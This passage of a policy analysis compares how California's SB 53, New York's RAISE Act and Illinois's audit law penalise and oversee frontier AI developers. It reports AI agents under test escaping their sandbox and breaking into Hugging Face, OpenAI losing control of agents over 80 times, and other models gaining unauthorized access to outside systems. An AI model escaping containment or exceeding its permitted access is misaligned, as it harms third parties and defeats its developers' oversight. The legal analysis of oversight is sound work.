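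These objections conflate standards for auditing with standards for safe AI. Accountants already have rules for gathering and reporting evidence about a company's claims, and AB 1405 accepts reports that licensed accountants prepare under those rules. There is no agreement on how to measure whether a frontier model is safe enough, but this matters less for an audit against the developer's own framework, so NetChoice overstates its case when it calls the mandate impossible. TechNet's complaint is harder to dismiss because the act does not define "substantially complied" or "material". Two competent auditors could disagree over whether a company that ran a promised test in half the planned time had materially deviated from its framework.

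The supply of auditors is a separate problem. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) warned the bill's Senate sponsor that "a sufficient market of qualified auditors does not yet exist". MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the 2028 start leaves roughly a year and a half to build one. California's abandoned 2025 proposal would have allowed until 2030. However, the revenue threshold keeps the number of audits small, and only a handful of models exceeded the computing threshold in mid-2026, so Illinois needs only enough competent teams by 2028 to audit a few companies.

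Stricter independence rules could make audit teams harder to assemble. The people who best understand frontier safety testing may well have worked recently for a developer, and California's 12-month rule would bar some of them from auditing their former employers. Illinois has no such rule, which makes hiring easier but increases the risk that auditors will be lenient with former colleagues.

The Business Software Alliance opposed California's bills even though they did not make audits compulsory. In a letter about an earlier version of AB 1405, BSA (2025) argued that AI auditing was immature, that the bill would cut short work on global standards, and that impact assessments would do more to encourage responsible AI. A year later, BSA called both California bills premature because the state would be setting up its own regime without the infrastructure to support it. That criticism applies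 better to Illinois, which requires audits before the auditing profession has matured, while California is writing criteria and building a registry without requiring audits. BSA's worry about a separate California system is more persuasive, although SB 813 directs the agency to align its criteria with existing standards where practicable. If companies write their own impact assessments, there is also still no independent check on them.

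OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies most likely to face the Illinois audits, supported SB 315. The bill passed the House unanimously, and only five senators voted against it. Dougherty reports that Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told a Senate committee in April that Illinois, California and New York could lead in "advancing aligned frameworks", though the company still thought the federal government was well placed to lead on frontier safety. The two companies' support weakens the claim that developers cannot comply, but it is poor evidence that the audits will be demanding, because a developer writes its own framework, chooses its own auditor and can dismiss a difficult one the following year.

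California's 2025 working group counted contractors as second parties, so by its standard no auditor hired under the Illinois act would be a third party. State accreditation, which Gounardes has proposed for New York, would limit a developer's choice of firm, but the developer would still choose and pay its auditor. A state could remove that tie by assigning the auditor itself and paying from a fund to which all large developers contribute. Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering its act, but each developer hires its own auditor.

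## Civil penalties under California's SB 53

With no auditor to look for breaches, California relies on its attorney general to find them and sue. SB 53's penalty section is two sentences long and applies only to large frontier developers. The attorney general can seek a penalty from a developer that:

- fails to publish a document the act requires, or to send it to the state, or produces one that falls short of the requirements;
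- makes a false or misleading statement that the act prohibits;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework.

The civil penalty for each violation depends on its severity, up to $1 million. Under SB 53, a penalty "shall be recovered in a civil action brought only by the Attorney General", so district attorneys, city attorneys and private citizens cannot sue for it.

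The required documents are the framework and any modified version of it, a transparency report for each new model, and regular summaries of the risks from internal use. Smaller frontier developers must publish a shorter transparency report, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty section does not cover these developers, so a start-up with $400 million in revenue could conceal an incident without facing a penalty under SB 53.

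Under the act's good-faith defence, a developer is not liable for a misleading statement that it made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. Both conditions must be met, so an executive who sincerely announced that testing was complete, without checking, might still expose the company to a penalty. The defence covers only statements, so an honest mistake in following the framework is still a violation, although a court could treat it as less severe.

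### Powers the act leaves out

The penalty section does not authorize injunctions. The act also does not require audits or give any official the right to inspect a developer's offices, records or models. It mentions outside evaluators in two places: the framework must describe the developer's approach to using third parties to assess risks and safeguards, and the transparency report must disclose the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could meet the transparency report requirement by saying so.

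*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a law that trusts companies to design their own risk management and empowers government bodies to verify their claims. The law's text contains much more about companies' own risk management than about government verification. In practice, verification depends on the attorney general's general power to issue subpoenas, which companies can resist. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the company answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

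SB 53's duties are cumulative and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". The attorney general can therefore still use the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), California's general statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, though this doesn't settle whether a court could appoint a monitor under the UCL. Private groups can also try to sue under the UCL, since SB 53 reserves only its own penalties for the attorney general. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which three other groups joined, asks a San Francisco court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX.

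### Whistleblowers and the Office of Emergency Services

The act provides for injunctions only when a developer retaliates against a whistleblower. A "covered employee" is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish such an employee for giving information to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that it shows a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk.

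A covered employee who sues can ask straight away for a temporary order, such as one reversing a dismissal. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the developer broke the whistleblower rules, and must consider whether inaction would frighten other staff into silence. The order stays in force during an appeal. At trial, the employee must show that the disclosure probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. The court can also award legal fees to an employee who wins.

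These rules are generous to the employees they cover, but they don't cover many people. The final amendments removed contractors, according to an analysis for the California Assembly, and Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, also reports that late changes narrowed eligibility. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower statute. An injunction under these provisions would protect a person who reported a skipped test but would not make the company run it.

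The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's response to disasters, receives incident reports from developers and the public. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Cal OES must review developers' reports and may review those from the public.

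Cal OES also receives summaries of any assessment a large developer makes of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. The act requires these summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies, and Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page repeats this schedule. Cal OES may forward incident reports to other state agencies, but the act gives it no power to inspect a developer or impose a penalty.

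From January 2027, Cal OES must report every year on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must report on disclosures from covered employees. Both reports go to the legislature and the governor, with the information anonymized and aggregated. The attorney general does not have to disclose how many investigations the office opened, how many complaints it received from watchdog groups or how many penalties it sought. Because there are only a few large developers to report on, officials may have trouble publishing much more than totals without identifying a company.

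### The skipped test under SB 53

The hypothetical company clearly breached its framework, and the attorney general would not have to prove danger or harm. The number of violations is harder to determine because the act does not define "violation."

The company would argue that it made one decision, to release early, and so committed one violation. The attorney general could answer that the company broke two separate promises. The transparency report might add a third violation, because omitting the test could mislead readers about whether the company had followed its framework. Managers who knew that staff had skipped the test would struggle to show good faith.

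The attorney general could also argue that the transparency report did not comply with the act, but this is the weakest claim. The act requires a summary of the assessments the company conducted under its framework, and the company conducted no biological assessment. A court might also object to penalizing the same omission twice.

| What the court counts | Violations | Maximum penalty | Share of $5 billion revenue |
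|---|---|---|---|
| The early release | 1 | $1 million | 0.02% |
| The missing test and the missing review | 2 | $2 million | 0.04% |
| Both, plus a misleading statement | 3 | $3 million | 0.06% |
| All of these, plus a deficient document | 4 | $4 million | 0.08% |

The total could be far larger if each day the model stayed on the market counted as a new violation. Thirty days would allow a penalty of up to $30 million (30 × $1 million) for a single broken promise. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, wrote that penalties could depend on how long a breach lasted, but the act mentions only severity and has no daily penalty. To argue for daily counting, the attorney general could cite a clause that requires courts to interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes. Even so, one to three violations seems more likely than thirty.

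The court could also impose less than the maximum. Deliberately skipping the test makes the violation more severe, but the absence of injuries and earlier violations supports a lower penalty.

These penalties are small compared with what the company might gain by launching three weeks early. At $5 billion a year, it takes in about $288 million in three weeks ($5 billion × 3 ÷ 52). If the new model raised revenue by 1% over those weeks, launching early would bring in an extra $2.9 million, close to the maximum penalty for three violations. The company would also have to weigh legal costs, bad publicity and the chance of a suit under another law, but it might expect never to be caught. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold for large developers, a $1 million penalty would be about 0.2% of revenue, ten times the share for the $5 billion company.

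### Firm promises and vague ones

The duty to follow a published framework makes a voluntary promise legally binding. It also means the state does not have to decide which safety tests are best. In the skipped-test example, the attorney general needs only the framework, the release date and evidence that the test was not run.

SB 53 lets each developer decide what to promise in its framework, which must describe how the company "approaches" each of the ten topics. When the bill was at the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it would have required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail", but legislators later dropped that phrase. A company therefore risks much less by promising "appropriate" testing than by naming a test and a deadline, because it can then be penalized for skipping the test or missing the deadline.

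OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the requirements of SB 53 and European Union rules, includes some promises that an investigator could check. OpenAI commits to running a suite of evaluations on covered models before deployment, documenting why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and reassessing the framework at least once every 12 months. Other passages give OpenAI more discretion. It "may" seek advice from outside experts, uses its risk tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and decides whether a model has reached a threshold partly through "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

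The case against the hypothetical company would be much harder to make if it had used OpenAI's wording, because it did run some evaluations before release. The attorney general would have to argue that a suite of evaluations is incomplete without a biological weapons test, and the company could reply that it never promised that test.

The penalty section covers documents that do not comply with the act, so the attorney general could seek penalties for a framework made up of generalities by arguing that it fails to describe the company's approach at all. That would be harder to prove than that a company missed a test, and a judge might be reluctant to decide how much detail is enough when the legislature did not.

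Developers can also change the commitments in their frameworks, but the act requires them to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The hypothetical company could have removed the biological test from its framework on 29 February 2028, released the model the next day and published the change as late as 30 March. It would have had to make the change before the release, and falsely claiming afterwards that it had done so would risk a penalty. The act does not require the justification to be a good one, though publishing it might embarrass the company.

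OpenAI has designated a newer document as its framework under SB 53, but it has also kept its older Preparedness Framework, which describes its own approach to severe risks and includes practices that go beyond current law. OpenAI would probably argue that breaking a promise found only in the older document does not violate the act. The attorney general could respond that the act defines a frontier AI framework by its content, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and that the Preparedness Framework fits the definition. Even if OpenAI won that argument, it could still face a penalty for misleading the public about how it manages catastrophic risk.

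### Complaints against OpenAI in 2026

The first public allegation of a breach came in February 2026, within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its safety commitments when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* safety report said the model was the first that the company treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity, although OpenAI had no definitive evidence that it had reached that level.

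According to Nolan, the Midas Project argued that the "High" classification required safeguards against misalignment, in case the model deceived people or sabotaged safety work. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the wording of its Preparedness Framework "ambiguous" and said the model's safety report had clarified what it meant.

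Two parts of this defence are open to challenge. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests, and Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, rejected the claim that the framework was ambiguous. If Calvin is right, clarifying the framework in a model's safety report is a poor substitute for amending it. If the framework is ambiguous, a court would have to choose between two plausible readings, and SB 53 has no rule that an unclear promise counts against the company that wrote it. OpenAI's statement that it was "confident" in its compliance could be lawful even if the company was wrong, provided its confidence was sincere and reasonable.

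The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Fortune (2026) reported that after the July break-in, experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards.

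The Midas Project made a second set of allegations in September. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the group counted at least three violations because OpenAI had published no risk tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had instead evaluated GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project objected that this older document has no assessment for loss of control, a risk the newer one covers. OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance.

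The newer framework is less definite than Forlini's description of it as a promise to assign every model a tier in four risk categories. It sets out tiers for cyber offense, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and for loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation, and it uses tiers only where "appropriate and practicable". The Midas Project has a better argument from another passage, in which OpenAI commits to documenting the results of its risk assessments in its transparency reports. SB 53 requires a summary of those results anyway. But if OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it could argue that it had no results to report.

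The maximum penalty in this dispute also depends on how violations are counted. It would be $1 million if the decision not to publish tiers counts as one violation, $3 million if three releases count separately, and $9 million if three missing tiers count separately for each release.

SB 53 does not require the attorney general to answer a complaint of this kind. The public can report critical safety incidents to Cal OES, but the act provides no similar channel for reporting that a company has broken its framework. The attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, but the title page of that lawsuit's complaint cited the UCL and a public nuisance statute, not SB 53. Neither of the Midas Project's complaints had led to a publicly reported penalty by early December.

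### Why the July 2026 break-in was not reportable

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California officials said the event did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

Three of the four events that count as critical safety incidents require actual harm. By public accounts, the break-in compromised computer systems but injured nobody, so it did not qualify as loss of control or as tampering with a model's weights. An autonomous cyberattack can also count as a materialized catastrophic risk, but if nobody is hurt, it must cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

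The fourth event, a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, does not require injury or damage. The act excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", which covers tests designed to provoke deception of the developer but not necessarily tests of hacking ability. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, which goes further than the text.

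The state could therefore have argued that the break-in was reportable. It would have had to show that the agents deceived OpenAI, which is different from escaping unnoticed, and that their conduct raised the risk of a catastrophe. Neither point is obvious, so the officials' conclusion is defensible, but the exclusion for evaluations does not by itself determine whether the break-in was reportable.

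The legislature deliberately narrowed the definition of an incident. According to the California Assembly's analysis, the final changes limited certain categories to incidents that result in harm. The state may therefore not learn about near misses, which could reveal failing controls at a company before anyone gets hurt. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Mission Local reports that SB 53 also did not cover incidents in which models from Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems.

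Pho reports that Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, considers the narrower law, SB 53, a mistake. SB 1047's definition of an incident could have covered some control failures that hurt nobody. Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The act requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates each year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The definition of an incident is not among them, and the legislature would have to pass another bill to change it.

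A break-in that a developer does not have to report could still involve a breach of its framework. OpenAI's framework describes model execution as "sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning in a closed environment with limits on outgoing network connections. If investigators found that the test environment lacked those limits, the attorney general could seek a penalty against OpenAI for failing to follow its framework. OpenAI could respond that the framework's risk procedures apply mainly to models it has released, and to internal models only "in some cases".

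### What OpenAI asked California to change

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. It wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's proposed definition covers conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development to keep models from getting around a company's internal controls.

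The proposed definition requires neither injury nor a billion dollars in damage, so it would fit the Hugging Face break-in much better than the current one. Because it uses the word "could", it also includes some near misses. But it is limited to other organizations' systems and confidential information. It would not cover agents that took over a developer's own research computers, and it might not cover agents that defaced a public website without being able to reach any private data. The cybersecurity requirements might help prevent a takeover of the developer's computers, but they would not necessarily require the developer to report one to the state.

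Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, warned that the cost of monitoring and security staff could create a "moat" protecting established companies from smaller competitors, though he accepted that the protections might also be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI had itself argued in 2025 that early-stage companies often cannot absorb the compliance costs that large firms can.

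The strength of that objection depends on who would have to comply. If legislators placed the new duties only on large frontier developers, companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue would be exempt. If legislators applied the duties to every frontier developer, as the existing incident rules do, smaller companies would also have to pay for monitoring.

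## New York's RAISE Act and its oversight office

To administer the RAISE Act, New York has created an office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates the state's banks, insurers and cryptocurrency companies. California divides the administration of SB 53 among agencies that have other main jobs. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that New York's office has broad authority to write regulations, which the agency overseeing SB 53 lacks. But the office has only narrow power to punish developers, and the act does not expressly let it inspect them.

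### From the June 2025 bill to the final act

The bill that legislators passed in June 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), resembled SB 1047 more than SB 53. It would have required large developers to put safeguards in place against an unreasonable risk of "critical harm" and barred them from releasing a model that still posed such a risk. The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from specified causes such as a biological weapon.

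In her signing memorandum that December, quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, Hochul objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The chapter amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026), then replaced the entire article with text based largely on California's law.

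| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Final act, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main target | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Limit on release | No release at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None |
| Test records | Enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests | Published summaries of risk assessments |
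| State access to the safety protocol or framework | On request, with redactions only where federal law requires them | No express right to an unredacted copy |
| Reportable incidents | Includes control failures that demonstrably raise the risk of critical harm | The same four events as in California |
| Who receives incident reports | The attorney general and the state's homeland security division | The DFS office |
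| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Injunctions | Yes | Not in the act |
| Power to write regulations | None in the bill | The DFS office |

Hochul's objection applies to the ban on unreasonable risk, since developers would have had to guess how much risk a court would tolerate. It does not explain the lower penalties or the removal of injunctions, because the original provisions on penalties and injunctions were not vague. A wish to match California's law better explains those changes.

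Neither version requires an audit, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists an annual audit among the act's duties. Legislators had removed the audit duty, along with a provision that would have helped auditors. The bill that the New York State Senate first considered in March 2025 called for protocols specific enough for a third party to check, as SB 1047 did.

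### Registration, fees and reports

DFS has named the office DIGIT, for Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. On 21 September 2026, Hochul announced its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Gilman is a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the office opened its registration portal on 10 November and that large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027. Neither article mentions proposed regulations.

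To register, a developer files a disclosure statement listing its business names, the addresses of its headquarters and New York offices, and three contacts for state inquiries. A privately held company must also list everyone who has owned 5% or more of it in the previous five years. A publicly traded company lists only owners of 50% or more, so many would have nobody to list. Developers renew the statement every two years, or sooner if a model changes hands or the information changes materially. The office publishes the names of registered developers.

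No large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement. Although registration resembles a licence, the act gives the office no express power to reject a complete statement or revoke a registration because a company is unsafe.

Large developers also pay for the office. DFS divides the direct and indirect costs of administering the act among them "in pro rata shares", but the act does not specify whether the shares depend on revenue, the number of models or something else. It also sets no cap on the total, so developers could have to pay for a sizeable technical staff.

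All frontier developers, including smaller ones, must report a critical safety incident to the office within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so. California allows 15 days. The shorter deadline does not make more events reportable, and OpenAI's July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face would probably have fallen outside New York's definition for the same reasons as in California.

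Every three months, large developers must send the office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. A developer can ask for a different schedule, but the office has to agree to it. In California, the developer only has to specify one.

The office may pass incident reports and risk summaries to other government bodies, and it must consider passing them to the attorney general. The public cannot obtain them through a records request. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states could exchange these confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

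Starting in January 2028, the office must send the governor and legislative leaders an annual report with anonymized information on incidents. It can recommend changes to any part of the act, including the definition of an incident, which California's yearly review does not cover.

### Who can punish which breach

The office can impose penalties itself, after notice and a hearing, but only for breaches of the registration and payment rules in the New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). To penalize breaches of the safety duties, the attorney general has to sue under the New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026), and a court sets the penalty based on the violation's severity.

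| Breach by a large frontier developer | Who can act under the RAISE Act | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| No current disclosure statement | The office, and probably the attorney general | $1,000 a day from the office; $1 million, then $3 million, in court |
| False information in the statement | The office, and probably the attorney general | $1,000 a day until corrected; $1 million, then $3 million, in court |
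| Unpaid share of the office's costs | The office | An amount equal to the sum owed |
| Missing or deficient framework, transparency report or risk summary | The attorney general only | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Misleading statement about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework | The attorney general only | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Unreported critical safety incident | The attorney general only | $1 million, then $3 million |
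| Failure to comply with its own framework | The attorney general only | $1 million, then $3 million |

The overlap in the first two rows depends on whether a disclosure statement counts as a document that the developer must "transmit" under the act. Pozza and colleagues read the penalty section as including it. The question matters because a company that ignored registration for a year would owe the office only $365,000 (365 × $1,000) in daily penalties, or about 0.007% for a company with $5 billion in revenue.

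As in California, the attorney general can seek penalties only from large frontier developers. The final act does not mention injunctions, but the attorney general could seek one under Executive Law 63(12), the state's general statute against repeated fraud and illegality in business. A developer could argue that legislators deliberately removed injunctions when they rewrote the bill. That argument weighs against reading an injunction power into the penalty section, but it is a weak reason to deny the attorney general a remedy that another statute already provides.

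### The attorney general's AI unit

On 17 November 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency (ASSET) Unit. Cristy Phillips, formerly special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, will head the unit, which will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). EconoTimes reported that hiring was under way.

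The unit belongs to the Economic Justice Division and will share its expertise with the rest of the office (James, 2026, *Here's What My Office Did This Week*). It will also help enforce laws on chatbots' responses to suicidal users, chatbot features that may harm children, and intimate images. Those laws will probably produce many more complaints than the RAISE Act, which covers only a few companies, so the unit may not spend much time on frontier developers.

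Responsibility for the act is split between two independent offices. The head of DFS answers to the governor, but the attorney general does not. If DIGIT finds evidence that a developer broke its own framework, it can forward the evidence to the attorney general but cannot require a lawsuit. The attorney general can also sue without waiting for DIGIT.

### Whether the office could inspect a developer or demand its records

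The RAISE Act contains no inspection clause, no subpoena clause and no general duty to open records to the state. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the oversight office as "tasked with monitoring compliance", but the act gives it the less specific task of "implementation of this article".

A developer resisting an inspection could point out that legislators removed a provision in the June 2025 text that gave the attorney general and the homeland security division access to safety protocols on request. The final act's findings also describe incident reporting as what "enables the government to monitor effectively", which suggests that legislators expected the state to monitor developers by reading reports rather than visiting offices.

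The state could reply that the disclosure statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and that each developer must name people to answer the office's inquiries. Developers must also keep the unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, which would have little point if no official could ever see them. These arguments support access to documents more strongly than visits. Even for documents, though, a court might read "all the information" as covering only the kind of identifying details that the act goes on to list, and the retention duty would still make sense if only the attorney general could obtain the records, in an investigation or lawsuit.

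The office's best way to get documents is to adopt a regulation. Section 1429 lets it adopt rules to implement the act "as needed" and consider additional reporting or publication requirements. Its examples include sending frameworks to the office and "sharing plans and protocols". On one reading, the second example would let the office make developers hand over their internal safety plans. But the quoted words follow "post-critical safety incident information" and a comma that may be a drafting error. Without the comma, the example would cover only plans for sharing information after an incident. Because the list is not exhaustive, the office could probably require developers to send it specified documents on either reading.

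On-site examination is harder to justify because letting officials into a building to question staff and inspect systems is neither reporting nor publication. The state might argue that DFS's investigative powers under the Financial Services Law apply to every law the department administers. A developer would answer that the legislature gave DFS those powers to supervise finance and did not extend them when it put the RAISE Act in the General Business Law. No court has decided whether those powers cover AI developers.

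An informal question could still be useful. The ban on materially misleading statements about compliance with a framework is not limited to published documents, so it would cover a letter to DIGIT. A developer could refuse to say whether it had run a particular test, but a false answer would risk a penalty of up to $1 million.

New York is also setting up a state centre to conduct "independent" testing of frontier systems, which Hochul announced in November 2026 (Spangler, *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*, 2026). Its researchers will examine whether systems are secure, can be manipulated or can produce dangerous results (CBS News, *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*, 2026). The RAISE Act does not require developers to give the centre any access. Without their agreement, it could examine only products already available to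 customers, not unreleased models or internal safety records.

### Whether the office could require audits by regulation

One argument for an audit regulation is that section 1429 is broad. It covers additional reporting requirements that "facilitate safety and transparency", and the office could frame an audit as one by requiring companies to submit an independent firm's report each year on whether they complied with their frameworks. The act already requires a framework to cover the use of third parties to assess risks, so outside assessment would not be a new idea. Its findings also call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures", and a company's report on its own compliance is not very objective.

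In finance, DFS's cybersecurity rules already require the largest companies they cover to have their security programmes independently audited, although a company's internal auditors may do the work. This precedent shows that the department regards audits as an ordinary regulatory tool. It does not settle whether the RAISE Act allows DFS to require them, because the cybersecurity rules rest on other statutes and apply to companies that DFS already supervises.

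Developers would argue that an audit rule goes beyond requiring information, because it makes a company hire an outsider, open its records and create a report that would not otherwise exist. A framework must cover the use of third parties, but it could apparently state that the developer uses none. Section 1429 also provides only that the office "may consider" additional requirements. The office would reply that a power to consider requirements is pointless without a power to adopt them, and a court would probably agree.

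A bigger problem for the office is that legislators removed an audit duty from the bill in 2025, and Gounardes proposed a new one in 2026 by amending the act. New York's highest court relied partly on similar history in *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), when it struck down a state health council's restrictions on indoor smoking. The legislature had repeatedly tried and failed to agree on such restrictions, and the court held that the council had made a policy choice that belonged to elected legislators.

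DIGIT would be in a stronger position than the health council, because section 1429 gives it specific authority over safety and transparency reporting for a small group of companies. But legislators are unlikely to have dropped the audit in order to leave the details to a regulator, because the June 2025 bill, which no longer included the audit, gave no regulator rulemaking power. On balance, developers would have the better argument against a rule that simply ordered annual outside audits.

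The office could probably get part of the benefit with less ambitious rules. It could require a senior executive at each developer to send a yearly statement listing each test the developer promised in its framework, the date staff ran it and any departures from the plan. It could also require developers to disclose whether an outside firm had checked the statement, and to send the office any report from that firm. Both would be ordinary reporting requirements, and neither would force a developer to hire anyone.

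A rule requiring developers to submit a completed audit report would be easier to enforce than one that only required them to give an auditor access. The attorney general can seek penalties when a developer fails to transmit a document required "under this article", which arguably includes one required by a regulation. But the penalty section has no category for refusing to cooperate with an auditor.

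The same power might let New York collect reports on near misses, which California could do only by passing another bill. A developer would object that the legislature had defined reportable incidents and the office could not add to the list. The office could answer that section 1429 allows *additional* reporting, and that "additional" would mean little if the office were limited to the statute's own list. This argument is stronger than the one for audits, because the developer already has the information in a near-miss report.

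Technical safeguards would be harder to require by regulation. In September, Hochul said the state could look into an AI "kill switch", according to Spangler. An order to build one would regulate how a system works, not what its developer reports, so it would probably need new legislation. Hochul may ask for such legislation, since AI regulation will be a key topic of her next annual address to the legislature (Wilson, 2026, *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*).

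### Whether the office could impose a monitor

The RAISE Act almost certainly does not let the office install an independent monitor at a developer that refuses one. After a hearing, the office can levy the daily penalty and collect unpaid assessments. The act does not let the office order a company to change its conduct, and only a court can impose the act's penalties for safety breaches.

The state's best counterargument would combine the registration rule with the office's rulemaking power. A large developer may not operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement, so the office might adopt a regulation requiring a company that had broken its framework to accept a monitor before renewing its statement. But the act describes the statement as a filing of information and doesn't mention conditions, and a court would be unlikely to read a provision about addresses,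 owners and contacts as authority to impose a monitor.

A developer could still accept a monitor in a settlement. DFS has obtained monitors at banks and cryptocurrency companies through consent orders, but it could threaten those companies' licences, whereas DIGIT can threaten an AI developer with a penalty of $1,000 a day for a registration failure. Fear of a lawsuit by the attorney general, bad publicity or a stricter law would be more likely than that penalty to make a developer agree to a monitor.

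### The skipped test under the RAISE Act

The act covers the company's model because customers in New York can use it. As in California, the early release breaches the framework. DIGIT cannot penalize that breach, but the attorney general can sue over it.

The maximum penalty could be higher than in California. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, whereas New York's cap rises to $3 million for each "subsequent" violation. The act does not define "subsequent", so the attorney general could argue that it means every violation after the first, even in the same case.

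| What the court counts | Maximum in California | Maximum in New York on the attorney general's reading |
|---|---|---|
| The early release | $1 million | $1 million |
| The missing test and the missing review | $2 million | $4 million |
| Both, plus a misleading statement | $3 million | $7 million |
| All of these, plus a deficient document | $4 million | $10 million |

The company would answer that "subsequent" refers to an offence by a company that has already broken the law, and that everything happened in a single launch. On that reading, New York's maximums would be the same as California's. The company may well win this point, because higher penalties for later violations are usually meant to punish repeat offenders. Even $10 million would be only 0.2% of its annual revenue.

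The misleading-statement claim is also open to dispute. The June 2025 bill would have banned knowing "omissions" in or regarding the documents it required, but the final act refers only to false or misleading statements. So the attorney general would have to argue that listing some tests implied that staff had run every promised test.

New York is more likely than California to discover the gap through routine supervision, provided DIGIT's staff compare the framework with the transparency report. They could then ask the company's named contact whether anyone ran the biological test. If the office had adopted a rule requiring a yearly statement of promised tests, an executive would have to disclose the omission or sign a false statement.

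New York's frontier law would give an employee who wanted to report the skipped test less protection than California's would. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so the employee would have to rely on other state law. However, according to Spangler, James's office publicized its portal in September for technology workers with information about dangerous and potentially illegal AI development.

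Neither state's frontier act would let a judge order the company to run the test, although the June 2025 version of the RAISE Act would have.

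## Whether a California court could order a monitor

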